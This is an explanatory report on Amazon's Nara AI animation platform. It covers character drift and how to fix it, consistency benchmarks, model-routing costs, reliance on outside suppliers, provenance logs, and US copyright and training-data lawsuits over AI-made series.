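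In October, Barmack (2026) reported in *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back* that Prime Video was also streaming *Castle Walls*, a two-episode melodrama from the Turkish company Ay Yapım, for which AI did much of the visual work. Ay Yapım was not among the creators Amazon named in May, so it probably had no access to Nara.

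## Keeping a character the same from shot to shot

Amazon's boldest technical claim for Nara, in a May announcement reported by TV Technology, is that the platform solves "character consistency, smooth motion between shots, and cross-shot continuity". Amazon says it does this by combining outside video models with others trained on Amazon's own titles, and that no single model could manage it alone. The announcement gives no measurements. The many papers published on the same problem since 2025 are a better guide to which parts of it have good solutions.

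### Why the character changes

Suppose a team asks a video model for two shots of the girl in the yellow raincoat, in separate requests. The written description is the same both times, but it fits a huge number of girls and coats. The model has to fill in everything the description leaves out, such as the shape of the girl's nose, the number of buttons and the exact yellow. Because each shot starts from fresh noise, these details may differ between shots. This is drift, an unwanted change in a character, an object or a style between AI outputs or within one. A longer description helps a little because it can specify details such as four brass buttons, but it can't fully specify a face.

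A conventional 3D film mostly keeps its characters consistent because every shot loads the same stored character. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation through Identity Memory* (2026) says characters drift in appearance because most diffusion models have no equivalent and make each picture independently. The paper studies still pictures of cartoon characters, but video has the same weakness. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Mise-en-Video* that systems that generate shots separately and splice them together often fail to keep identity and style consistent.

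Errors add up when each shot starts from the end of the last one, which is the obvious way to keep a character the same. If a character's coat loses a button in the second shot, the third shot starts with the button missing, and the coat may lose another. *GroundShot* (Lai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors pass from shot to shot until a character or a place has changed substantially.

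### Reference images

The simplest remedy is to give the model a picture of the character with each request. The software turns the picture into numbers that the network uses while it removes the noise. The picture specifies much of what the text leaves open, including the face, the colours and the main shapes of the costume. Many commercial video generators accept such pictures and, according to Lai and colleagues, already keep a character consistent within a shot.

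A front view of a character doesn't show the back of the coat, so the model has to generate the back itself and may do so differently each time. If the reference is a whole film frame with two people in a kitchen, the model also has to match each feature to the right person. Lai and colleagues say this matching becomes less reliable as scenes get more complex.

A model can also copy the reference picture too closely. *AnyPhoto* (2026), a paper on generated group photographs, measures this "copy-paste" bias by checking whether a generated face is closer to the reference picture than to another real photograph of the same person. In a film, a model with this fault might keep the girl's smile from the reference picture in a scene where she should be crying.

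With image-to-video, which Erwin's crew used on *House of David*, artists can check that the stills for all the shots match before paying for any video. But as Zou and colleagues point out, this guarantees consistency only across the shots' opening frames. If the girl turns round two seconds later, the model has to fill in whatever the still didn't show.

### Fine-tuning on a character's artwork

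Unlike using a reference image, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further. Retraining a whole video model would be very expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, a shortcut that *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models.

A neural network keeps most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W. Low-rank adaptation leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

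W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so the software can add the two together, but the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the number in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as r(n_in + n_out) trained numbers instead of n_in × n_out, where r is the rank (here, 8) and n_in and n_out are the widths of the layer's input and output.

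The low rank limits what the training can change. Matrix A picks out eight patterns in the layer's input, and matrix B determines what each adds to the output. This is often enough because the model can already draw wet cloth and lamplight, and only needs to learn how this girl and her coat look. The trained matrices also fit in a small separate file, so a studio can keep one for each character or style and leave the main model unchanged.

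Adapting a video model requires training more parameters than in this example, though still few compared with the model's total. *One Image Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that adapts a 14-billion-parameter video model to one person by training about 610 million parameters, equal to roughly 4 per cent of the model's size. Once the system is ready, adapting the model to each new person takes five training steps by default. According to *Fine-Tuning Open Video Generators for Cinematic Scene Synthesis* (2025), low-rank adaptation can be used to fine-tune models with billions of parameters on a single modern graphics processor, which even a small production could afford.

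The best-documented film example comes from Google, whose *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* describes an animated short that previewed at the Sundance Film Festival. The team fine-tuned Google's image model, Imagen, and its video model, Veo, on a few paintings. The heroine, Ada, has a tuft of hair and a bun that must always show in her outline and never cover her face, which no solid 3D shape can do from every angle. The fine-tuned Veo moved the hair smoothly into the correct place as Ada turned her head, which is hard to get from a single reference picture.

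Fine-tuning often leads to overfitting, in which the model memorises the examples along with their accidental details. *T-LoRA* (2025) describes an image model that, after 200 training steps on a picture of a cat, added a flower from that picture while still getting the cat wrong. Fine-tuning also does little to control movement. When Google's team gave the fine-tuned Veo only written requests, the result looked like Ada but moved in random and often bizarre ways. If the girl tears her sleeve halfway through the story, a model trained only on examples with intact sleeves will tend to show the sleeve intact in later shots.

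### Control with poses, depth and 3D models

An artist can control movement by giving the model a rough version of the shot. This might be a stick figure showing the joints, a depth map (a grey image whose brightness shows distance from the camera) or a plain rendering of a 3D character. The model then generates the finished surface.

Zou and colleagues built a system of this kind, which works in four steps:

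1. The user places a box around each character in a simple 3D scene, then moves and turns the boxes as the action requires.
2. The software colours every part of a box differently, so that the visible colours show which way the character is facing.
3. It draws the boxes as the camera would see them in each frame, and compresses the drawings into the same kind of number block that the video model uses.
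4. A copy of the first half of the model's layers processes the drawings, and the software adds the results to the corresponding layers of the original. These connections start at zero, so when training begins the model still behaves exactly as before.

The team also made each character's written description apply only inside that character's box in the picture. Otherwise the yellow of the girl's coat might spread to her friend's coat or to the wall. They built a collection of 160,000 videos to train and test the system.

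A box can make a character turn but can't control individual joints, such as an elbow. *ViPS* (2026) gives finer control by posing a 3D figure with a skeleton and using images of that figure to guide the video model. According to the paper, this leaves the appearance and texture up to the model. That suits an experiment but not a series with an approved costume, so pose control usually needs a reference image or fine-tuning as well.

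*From Rigging to Waving* (2025) goes further, with software that builds a full 3D model of a hand-drawn character and renders it in the required pose. A diffusion model then fills in the rest, using the rendering as a guide to both pose and appearance. This should keep the character much more consistent. But a person or program must first build a good 3D character, and the video model saves less work the more the rendering determines in advance.

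Characters that aren't shaped like people add another difficulty. The same paper reports that pose-controlled models work poorly on many stylised characters, and that collecting enough examples to train on would be impractical. *Joints, Camera, Action! Co-Generating 3D Motion and Video for Arbitrary Rigs* (October 2026) addresses this by giving the network a description of every joint in a rig, including its name, resting position and connections to other joints. This is relevant to Amazon because two of the series it ordered are about a duck and a cupcake.

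### Information from earlier shots

Artists can draw the girl in advance, but a generated shot also contains things that nobody designed, such as the pattern on the curtains behind her. The next shot in the same room should have the same curtains.

One solution is to generate several shots together, so that the network can compare them as it removes the noise. Zou and colleagues say this works well for consistency, but that most such systems accept only written directions. *FilmWeaver* (2025) adds that each shot is very short if they must all fit within the length of a normal clip. Its system instead makes the video piece by piece and keeps two stores of earlier material. One holds material from the current shot to keep movement smooth, and the other supplies frames from past shots that match the new request.

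Earlier frames aren't always good references, because a character may first appear very small in a wide shot. GroundShot, the system built by Lai and colleagues, reads the whole script, estimates which shot will show each character, object or place most clearly, and generates that shot first, even if it comes late in the story. It then cuts the character out of the picture, checks that the face is sharp and visible, and stores the result as the permanent reference. It uses that reference for every shot it generates afterwards, so a mistake in one shot need not carry over to the next. Lai and colleagues report better consistency than existing methods on a test they designed.

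The choice of reference is very important because a flaw in it can spread through the whole film. Deliberate changes to a character's appearance are also difficult to handle. *Choose What Returns* (2026) examines stories in which the same person appears in two outfits, one of which must reappear in a later scene. A system that recognises only the face can't determine which outfit to bring back.

### Measuring whether a character has stayed the same

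Researchers usually measure likeness with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to describe a picture. *One Model for All* (2025), which deals with clothing, explains the procedure for two common networks. CLIP turns each picture into 512 numbers, and DINOv2 turns it into 768. The software then treats the two lists, a and b, as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

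cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows that point in the same direction score 1.

A button missing from a character's coat hardly changes this score, though a viewer who knows the coat may notice at once. In the DINOv2 procedure, the network divides the picture into small squares, computes a numerical description of each one and averages the descriptions. If there are 256 squares and the button occupies one of them, its direct share of the average is 1/256. The button may also slightly affect the descriptions of other squares, because each description depends partly on the rest of the picture.

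Similarity scores also depend on which network produces them. *CtrlVTON* (2026), which tests virtual clothing try-on software, reports that CLIP mainly registers a garment's category, while an earlier version of DINO is more sensitive to its structure. A picture that scores well on CLIP but badly on DINO probably shows the right kind of coat with the wrong details. Using both networks still leaves gaps. In *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025), both gave high similarity scores on real photographs but were worse than specially trained networks at finding the correct match in a gallery of similar subjects.

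Scores also depend on which pictures the software compares. *Eevee* (2025) explains that one widely used score mainly checks whether a subject stays stable within a video, so a video can score well even if the character wears the wrong coat throughout. Face comparisons can make the opposite error. *DirectSwap* (2025) found that a frontal photograph can score about as low against the same person with a turned head as against a stranger. *Choose What Returns* reports separate scores for the face, the clothes and the match with the written request, because a perfect copy of the wrong shirt should pass one test and fail another.

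Human ratings are slower but can catch some of these mistakes. In *AnimeShooter* (2025), a study of animated video, ten people compared the character with a reference picture and scored 15 stories, with 60 shots in total, from 1 to 5.

### A test of 14 video systems

The most useful recent benchmark is *MSBench* (November 2026). Huang, Liang and colleagues wrote 300 short scripts, with 822 shots in total, and gave them to 14 video systems, which produced 3,950 videos. Each script specified the characters, places, camera and the time of every cut.

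To score consistency, a second AI model identified the recurring characters and objects, then rated how well their shapes, colours and clothes stayed the same on a five-point scale. It rated backgrounds in the same way. Face-recognition software compared the faces. The table gives results out of 100 for six of the systems on the 250 shorter scripts. The second column shows how many of the relevant scripts produced at least two shots, since consistency can't be measured in a video with only one.

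| System | Scripts with shots to compare (%) | Characters and objects | Backgrounds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 | 86.1 | 78.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | 97.7 | 93.1 | 88.6 | 65.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 97.7 | 92.0 | 85.8 | 58.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 57.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 16.8 | 92.5 | 84.9 | 65.4 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought | 99.2 | 47.4 | 41.6 | 48.1 |

VideoGen-of-Thought, a research system, generates each shot separately. Of the 14 systems, it scored second highest for visual beauty and by far the lowest for keeping characters, objects and backgrounds the same. It differs from the others in more than one way, but its results are still good evidence that separate generation causes drift. Hailuo's score of 92.5 is less impressive than it looks, because it usually produced a single shot instead of making the requested cuts.

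The benchmark's ratings of characters and objects in individual videos agreed only moderately with those of human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement), so a score of 94 doesn't mean that 94 per cent of the shots were right. Its rankings of whole systems matched people's overall preferences much more closely, with a correlation of 0.87.

The scripts also averaged fewer than three shots, far fewer than an animated short needs, and none ran longer than 15 seconds. But the systems had only text to work from, and a studio would certainly provide character artwork too. We therefore can't use the scores to predict how Nara would do, though they suggest that by late 2026 the best commercial models could keep a character fairly consistent for a few shots.

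### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a film has 60 shots, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right on the first try, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. For an even chance that all 60 are right, each shot would need about a 98.9 per cent chance.

At a 95 per cent success rate, a team making 60 shots can expect about three bad ones, which is manageable. If only 20 per cent of attempts succeed, a good shot takes five attempts on average, so 60 good shots take about 300. About six of the 60 will still be wrong after ten attempts. If the director needs two minutes to judge each clip, reviewing all 300 takes ten hours.

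A 20 per cent success rate for shots can reflect a much higher rate for each element, because all the elements have to be right at once. If the face, costume, props, room and movement are each right 73 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right in about 21 per cent of attempts.

These percentages are only examples, and real errors aren't independent. A better reference picture can improve every remaining shot, and a model may get a difficult hat wrong in all of them. Repairs also change the calculation, because a team can fix one small fault instead of throwing away the clip. Google's team built tools to regenerate just part of a picture. In one shot of Ada, a researcher marked where her hair looked too thin, and Veo added a tuft there. None of the film's final shots came from a single generation.

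### *Flicker*, Amazon's own example

The most detailed public account of drift at Amazon concerns *Flicker*, a film by FuzzyPixel. The studio's artists and producers test AWS products by making animated shorts with them, according to a Cartoon Brew article that AWS sponsored.

The team combined two of the standard remedies. It fine-tuned AI models on its handmade art and used 3D characters, props and sets to direct them. Even so, Fudge, the director, said that "there was always random drift in the AI output".

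Amazon says that Seungbae Bang's solution was to create "matching representations" between a 3D character's rig states and the AI's output. A rig state is the full group of settings that puts the character into a pose, such as the bend of an elbow and the tilt of the head. Presumably his software described the animator's pose and the model's picture in a common form so that it could relate the two. Amazon's description is consistent with the software either guiding the model during generation or correcting the result afterwards.

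Bang was well suited to the job. He wrote his doctoral thesis on automatic rigging before joining Amazon as an applied scientist, according to his biography from SIGGRAPH Asia (2022), a computer graphics conference. The bibliography page *Seungbae Bang* lists at least 14 papers up to 2025, the latest on making a 3D object from a single picture. None appears to describe the *Flicker* method, and Amazon doesn't seem to have published a technical paper on it. *From Rigging to Waving* covers a similar problem, but there is no sign that Bang used its method.

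Fudge said the drift was "significantly reduced", but Amazon gave no figures or before-and-after examples. Fudge's basic account is believable because Google's team had a similar experience. Its animators made rough versions of many shots in programs such as Maya, and researchers used fine-tuned models to turn them into finished pictures. In both films, fine-tuning alone gave too little control, so the artists had to provide the rest through their own poses or movements.

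*Flicker* is weaker evidence about what BuzzFeed, Hecht and Gutierrez used. Amazon hasn't said whether Bang's method became part of Nara, or whether it was ready for the beta. A rig-based method also needs a rigged 3D character. FuzzyPixel had made its own, but the partners would have had to build or adapt theirs during production, which The Decoder put at five weeks. Gutierrez's style may have helped him. His reel reportedly resembled stop-motion, where audiences are used to small jumps between frames, so the style itself could have hidden some drift.

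## Outside model providers and the protection of studio material

Nara depends partly on video models from other companies, which Amazon hasn't named. Amazon's description of these suppliers changed between February and May. In February, Reuters reported in a story carried by Interaksyon that the studio planned to work with "multiple large language model providers". The May announcement, as reported by TV Technology, referred to third-party video models that Amazon combines with its own.

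### Language models and video models

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It produces text and computer code, and many current models can also interpret images. On an animated series, it could break a script into a list of shots, find every scene in which a character wears a yellow raincoat, or turn a director's note into a detailed request for a video model. Nara's agents presumably run on such a model, since they have to follow instructions and operate other software.

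A video model makes the shot itself, and its mistakes usually take longer to fix than those in a shot list. A producer can correct a bad line in a minute, but a bad clip may have to be regenerated, and then somebody has to watch the replacement.

Reuters may have used "large language model" loosely to mean generative AI. Both descriptions could also be accurate, since a platform like Nara needs language models for its agents and video models to generate footage. Some companies, such as Google, sell both kinds.

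### Which outside models Amazon used

Samira Bakhtiar, who runs the AWS business for media, games and sports, named Luma and fal as partners in the May announcement, which is the closest thing to a list of suppliers. Luma makes video models. fal gives programmers access to more than 600 image, video and other media models from many companies, according to Sequoia Capital, a fal investor.

Bakhtiar was talking about AWS, which also sells to other studios, and she didn't say that Nara used either company. A partner of AWS may supply it with models, rent its computers, or both.

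The evidence from Amazon's own programmes is firmer, but it concerns different software. The Miami Herald reported that Erwin's crew made the Red Sea in *The Old Stories: Moses* with models from Kling and Luma, and there is no sign that the crew used Nara. A secondary website says The Hollywood Reporter named Kling among Amazon's outside models, but this second-hand account is too weak to settle whether Kling is one of them.

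Luma is the most likely of these names, because AWS already works with the company and a crew on an Amazon series has used its models. Kling would be a more awkward choice. The Ankler's *China's AI Made Slick Memes of Fat U.S. Workers* called it the best video generator of its time and asked how Hollywood could ignore it, despite its ties to China. A producer might use Kling for one wave, but building a platform around it for years of unreleased work is a bigger commitment, since the US or Chinese government could restrict the arrangement.

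Some other companies are more open about their suppliers. Adobe publishes a list of the outside models in its programs. Beeble, which sells AI effects software, has a table listing each model's supplier and status for business customers. According to the June 2026 version, Beeble obtained the image model Flux 2 Pro through fal. Amazon has less reason to publish such a list because it doesn't sell Nara, though creators who put unreleased designs into the platform would have good reason to ask for one.

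### Amazon's own models

Amazon says it trained a portfolio of models on its studio's "existing IP", meaning films, series and characters it owns. Creative Tech Orbit reported that Amazon trained Project Nara itself on this material. That must be shorthand, because Nara is a workspace that contains many models.

"Trained" could mean that Amazon built a video model from nothing or that it fine-tuned an existing one. The size of the library makes fine-tuning much more likely. MGM's catalogue held roughly 4,000 films and 17,000 television episodes when Amazon bought the company in 2022. At two hours per film and one per episode, that is 25,000 hours. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its video model, Movie Gen, on about 100 million clips. At ten seconds each, those would last about 278,000 hours, or 11 times as long. Amazon has other programmes to add, but probably not enough to close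 the gap. Cheng's description also suggests fine-tuning. According to The Decoder, he said of the generators now on sale, "We are turning those models into usable tools for the industry."

*Hollywood Embraces Video Generation* describes a 2024 deal in which Runway agreed to fine-tune a video model for another studio, Lionsgate. A Lionsgate executive expected to save "millions and millions of dollars". A year later, a person familiar with the project told TheWrap that the Lionsgate catalogue was too small to create a model. Lionsgate also had to trust an outside company with its films, whereas Amazon has the advantage of having the films, scientists and computers in-house.

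Jain's AWS tutorial, *Build character consistent storyboards using Amazon Nova in Amazon Bedrock*, gives a small example of what such a model can do. It uses frames from *Picchu*, another FuzzyPixel short, to fine-tune an Amazon image model on a girl called Mayu and her mother. The model can then draw storyboard ideas for sequels in which both characters look as they do in the film.

Sequels are the easiest case for a model trained on a studio's old films, because those films already show the characters. None of the three series Amazon ordered in May continues an Amazon title, so its old films contain no footage of the new characters, including the punk duck. A model trained on them might still have learned some general film craft, such as how a professionally lit night scene looks. Amazon hasn't published a comparison between its own models and the outside ones, so it is hard to say how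 much Amazon's models contributed to the shorts.

AWS supplies the computers for these tools. Video generation needs many expensive processors at some times and almost none at others. A studio that bought enough for its busiest week would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year, while a cloud company can rent them to somebody else. AWS's other customers in the business include the effects company Wētā FX, which Cartoon Brew reports is working with AWS while promising to train its models in-house. Nara is therefore also an advertisement for AWS, and Bakhtiar's claim that Amazon has assembled the industry's "only end-to-end AI content creation ecosystem" is best read as a sales pitch.

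### How model routing affects the cost

Model routing means sending each task to the model that suits it best. The May announcement describes it as a feature of Nara's architecture, which suggests that it is automatic. But Amazon's *How animated short Flicker came to life* refers to "a choice of AI tools in one place", which suggests that the artist decides. Nara may do both, recommending a model and letting the artist pick another.

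The cheapest model per clip is often not the cheapest per usable clip. Suppose that model A charges $1 for a clip of the girl in the raincoat, and the director accepts 20 per cent of its attempts. Model B charges $3, and the director accepts 75 per cent. The average cost of an accepted clip is:

(price per attempt + cost of reviewing it) / share of attempts accepted

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
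| Price per attempt | $1 | $3 |
| Attempts accepted | 20% | 75% |
| Cost per accepted clip, free review | $5 | $4 |
| Cost per accepted clip, $2 review | $15 | $6.67 |

A review costs $2 if someone who earns $60 an hour spends two minutes on each attempt. Adding that expense turns model B's narrow lead into a large one, because the reviewer has to watch all of model A's failures. To match model B, model A would need an acceptance rate of 25 per cent if reviews were free, and 45 per cent if they cost $2.

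The $1 price was realistic at least in 2024, when Runway charged between $0.60 and $1.20 for a clip of up to five seconds, according to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*. The acceptance rates are invented, and Amazon hasn't published any real ones.

The cheaper model may be the better choice for a different kind of shot. If the director accepts 80 per cent of model A's attempts at an empty street and 90 per cent of model B's, an accepted clip costs $3.75 from model A and $5.56 from model B, including reviews. For a film with 40 shots of the girl and 20 of empty streets, the clips would cost $675 using model A alone, about $378 using model B alone, and about $342 using model A for the streets and model B for the girl.

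Most of the saving comes from avoiding model A for the girl. Splitting the work between the two models saves only another $36, which would be cancelled out if a compositor at $60 an hour spent 36 minutes matching the colours of the streets to the rest of the film. Routing is more valuable when the models have very different strengths, such as when one is good at faces and another at water.

A router also needs the acceptance rates. Nara is well placed to collect them because the directors' comments and the generator are in the same program. The beta provided little data, however, because only a few teams were making a few minutes of film in different styles.

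### Relying on several suppliers

The main reason to use many suppliers is that nobody knows which video model will be best next year. Adobe's list has included four versions from Luma alone: Ray2, Ray3, Ray3.14 and an HDR version of Ray3.14, which offers a wider range of brightness. A studio tied to one supplier would have to wait for that company to catch up whenever a rival improved, and would be in a weak position to negotiate prices. Different models also suit different jobs, as Erwin found on *House of David*. He told mxdwn that what matters is "how you stack tools together".

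But a supplier can withdraw a model that a production depends on. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to make more than 200 of its characters available in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora. A series that had used Sora for half its episodes would have needed another model for the rest.

Changing models is especially difficult after fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation produces small files of corrections to one model's matrices, and these files generally don't work with a different model. If Amazon replaced the model used for a series, engineers would have to train a new file for each character, and artists would have to approve the results again. Even without fine-tuning, two models may render the same raincoat in slightly different yellows or blur a fast movement differently.

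A studio can limit these problems by using one model for a whole scene and requiring the supplier to keep an old version running until the series is finished. The best option is for the studio to run its own copy of the model, since the supplier can't then change it unexpectedly. Suppliers are often reluctant to provide a copy because the model is their main asset. Amazon hasn't said which of these arrangements it has.

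### How a studio keeps its material out of other models

A studio that uses an outside video model may send its provider unreleased designs, script pages and footage of actors. The provider could keep this material and train its next model on it, and that model might then generate characters resembling the studio's for other customers.

The basic protection is a contract, which should forbid the supplier to train on anything the studio sends or receives, set a date for deleting that material, and bind any subcontractors to the same terms. Subcontractors matter a great deal with services like fal, because the material may pass through one company on its way to another. Beeble tells its customers that third-party models "may come with different terms" from its own. But the studio can't easily detect a breach of contract, because it is very difficult to prove from a model's output that a particular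 drawing was in the training data.

Isolated hosting gives stronger protection because the supplier never receives the material. The cloud company runs a copy of the model on computers that the supplier can't reach. AWS sells such a service, Amazon Bedrock, and has told customers that model suppliers can't see their requests or results and that nobody uses this data to train the underlying models. The supplier has to trust AWS with a copy of its model, and some will refuse. Nara could well use Bedrock or something similar for at least some of its models, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this.

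The studio also has to restrict which files each team and its agents can open, because isolating its material from the supplier doesn't stop leaks inside the platform. A model fine-tuned on drawings of a character needs the same restrictions as the drawings, because anyone who can use the model can generate the character.

Amazon has said little about which of these methods it uses. Cheng said in February that other AI models must not absorb the studio's material, but gave no details. Only the studio and selected creators can use Nara, which keeps the number of users low but doesn't show where their material goes. Amazon has not published its contracts with suppliers or its terms for creators.

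Cheng's statement also leaves out Amazon's own models. A creator might reasonably want to know whether Amazon can train on work made in the beta, and what happens to a model fine-tuned on their drawings if they leave, as Gutierrez did. None of these measures can protect a series once it is on Prime Video. Another company can copy it illegally and train on it, and Amazon's main remedy is to sue.

### What a provenance record can prove

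Amazon says Nara keeps a complete provenance record, which is a log of where each element of a film came from and what people and models did to it. For the shot of the girl with the lantern, the record might contain the storyboard panels and the name of the artist who uploaded them, the animator's poses, the model's exact version, the written request, all five clips, and the compositor's repair of the button.

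To make such a log hard to falsify, software usually computes a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. If the log stores the hash with a reliable date, the studio can show years later that the drawing existed in exactly that form before the model generated the clip. But an outside party has to trust whoever keeps the log. C2PA, a common industry standard, addresses this by attaching to the file itself a digitally signed record that others can check. Amazon hasn't said whether Nara follows the standard.

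The log can show which account uploaded a drawing and when, but not whether the artist drew it or generated it with another program. It also can't establish who owned the drawing before it was uploaded to Nara. 80 Level's *Amazon greenlights three animated series created with AI* names Loryn Brantz as the creator of BuzzFeed's cupcake character. BuzzFeed's right to use the character without her depends on the terms under which she worked there, which an upload log doesn't record.

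Amazon keeps the log mainly for copyright reasons. At the May conference, Cheng said Nara tracks human input and provenance so that the studio can copyright its content and earn money from it.

### Copyright in AI-assisted films

In the United States, only a human being can be the author of a copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, explained how it applies this rule to AI in a report of January 2025. Its main conclusions are:

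- The use of AI as a tool doesn't remove protection from what a person creates. The Office gives the example of removing an unwanted crowd from a scene.
- A written request normally doesn't make the user the author of the result, because it leaves too much for the model to determine. Trying again with new wording doesn't help, since the Office sees this as rolling the dice again.
- If a person puts their own drawing into a model and it remains recognisable in the result, they keep the copyright in that part.
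- A person can also own their creative arrangement of AI-generated pieces, or their changes to them.

The Office decides each case on its facts. It also says that a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds can be copyrighted as a whole, even though the effects and backgrounds themselves cannot.

The leading court decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The decision confirms that a machine can't be the author, but it is much less useful for judging films like Amazon's, because Thaler's application claimed no human author.

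*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to the problem. Jason Allen won a Colorado art competition with a picture he had made using Midjourney, and said he had entered at least 624 requests to get it. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and he sued in 2024. His case is a warning for Amazon because even a long, detailed log of his work would have recorded effort that the Office does not count as authorship.

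A good record of the creative process can still help secure registration, though. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture that Kent Keirsey, the head of the software company Invoke, had assembled by repeatedly choosing areas and having a model fill them in. The Office had first refused, but it changed its decision after Invoke sent a time-lapse video showing his choices about what to put where. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces, but not the individual pieces.

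These rulings suggest how the law would treat the lantern shot. The designers' painting of the girl has full protection, so another company couldn't copy her even from a frame that a model generated. The animator has a good claim to the poses if they are recognisable in the finished clip. The editor's cutting also counts toward protection. But if the model generated the curtains and nobody designed them, a rival could probably copy them.

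Amazon's policy of having people contribute at every stage, as Cheng described it to Axios, is stricter than the law requires, since a film can have copyright even if some of its parts don't. The policy is still sensible for a studio that wants to sell toys and sequels, because the characters are the most valuable parts of a children's series and letting a model invent them would be a serious risk. Copyright applicants have to tell the Copyright Office about any substantial AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim. A studio that made hundreds of shots with several models would struggle to do this accurately without a log.

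All this concerns American law, but Prime Video is a worldwide service, and the law can differ in other countries. In 2023, a Chinese court recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image, partly because of the work the user had put into the prompts.

### Lawsuits over other companies' training data

Even if Amazon owns every protectable part of a series, it could still face a problem if an outside model was trained on other people's films without permission, as may be the case. Cartoon Brew reported in May that artists and unions were wary of such tools. Barmack wrote in October that it was still unsettled whose work had trained the models, and that Amazon and others were going ahead without an answer.

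Several of the lawsuits involve suppliers already mentioned here. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which Erwin's team had used for the first season of *House of David*. They accused it of training on their films and producing copies of characters such as Darth Vader. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit against Midjourney that September, and the three companies also sued MiniMax, which makes the Hailuo video generator, that month. Runway is a defendant in a case that artists brought in 2023 against several makers of image generators. A federal judge allowed the main copyright claims in that case to proceed in 2024.

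The best-known American rulings so far concern books. In June 2025 two federal judges in California considered whether AI training was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* decided that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also sided with the developer, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm, but he added that training would often be illegal if the model flooded the market with competing works. That argument could be stronger against a video model, because its clips can replace footage that a studio would otherwise license or film.

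The immediate danger for a studio is probably in the model's output. If a model generates a helmet for the girl's friend that looks like Darth Vader's and nobody notices, Disney can sue Amazon over the finished episode, whatever the courts decide about training. People who know the genre have to check for such resemblances, because the provenance record would show only that the helmet came from the model. A studio can also ask the supplier for an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone sues over the output. AWS offers one for its own Nova models, but an indemnity from a small start-up is worth little if the damages would bankrupt it.

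Amazon buys and builds AI models, but since 2024 it has also belonged to the Motion Picture Association, the trade group of the big Hollywood studios. In February 2026 the association alleged that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had used American films without permission on a massive scale. Seedance scored best on characters and faces among the six systems shown earlier from *MSBench*, so the model that would help most with drift may be one a Hollywood studio can't comfortably use.

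Amazon's own models may have the same problem. The company probably fine-tuned them from a general video model, in which case they retain what that model learned from its original training data, and the log of a production in Nara wouldn't show where that data came from.

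## What Amazon presented in May 2026

Amazon presented the results of the trial on 27 May at Culver Studios in Culver City, California, during AI on the Lot, an annual conference about AI in film and television. Cheng's session opened the event. The makers of the three chosen shorts also took the stage and urged other artists to learn to use AI. Creative Tech Orbit described the audience as largely AI enthusiasts and people with a stake in the technology, so its applause is a poor guide to how other people would react.

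Cheng was mostly upbeat, but he admitted that "AI is addictive" and that people must not let their brains go to waste, according to Malay Mail's *Amazon MGM backs AI-created kids’ series* (2026). Gutierrez predicted that bad AI work would make original work look more original.

### The three series

*Cupcake & Friends* is about a cupcake and her friends at a sleepover. In *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, a young K-pop band races through space to Planet Goo, where it must give a concert to bring back the music and save the aliens. *Punky Duck* would have followed a duck and his best friend, Smiley Cat, through an exaggerated Los Angeles full of alien invasions, giant monsters and telenovela-style family drama.

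These stories would test the software to very different degrees. A sleepover can take place in a few rooms with the same few characters, so artists can design nearly everything in advance and reuse it. A band is much harder because several characters have to sing and dance in time with the music, often in the same shot, and viewers quickly notice when a mouth doesn't match the song. *Punky Duck* would have needed a steady supply of new places and monsters, though audiences might forgive a few inconsistencies in a world that is supposed to be ridiculous.

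In the announcement, as TV Technology reported it, Amazon gave no episode counts, running times or budgets for the three series and said only that they would reach Prime Video "at a future date". According to The Decoder, all three were already in production.

The orders show that Amazon was confident enough to spend more money, but not that the shorts were cheap or quick to make. Amazon may also have had reasons that had little to do with the programmes. Creative Bloq's *KPop Demon Hunters fans are fuming over Amazon’s AI animation mockbuster* suggested that the company might see them mainly as a demonstration of Nara. The article is hostile, but the suggestion is reasonable. A series that saved nothing could still be worth making if the engineers learned from it what to fix or if it brought AWS new customers.

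### The first images

Malay Mail reported that the audience saw the first images of the series. The main accounts of the event leave out how much moving footage there was and how good it looked. TheWrap printed a still from *Punky Duck*, but a single attractive frame is the easiest thing to get from a video model, and viewers can only spot drift by comparing one moment with another.

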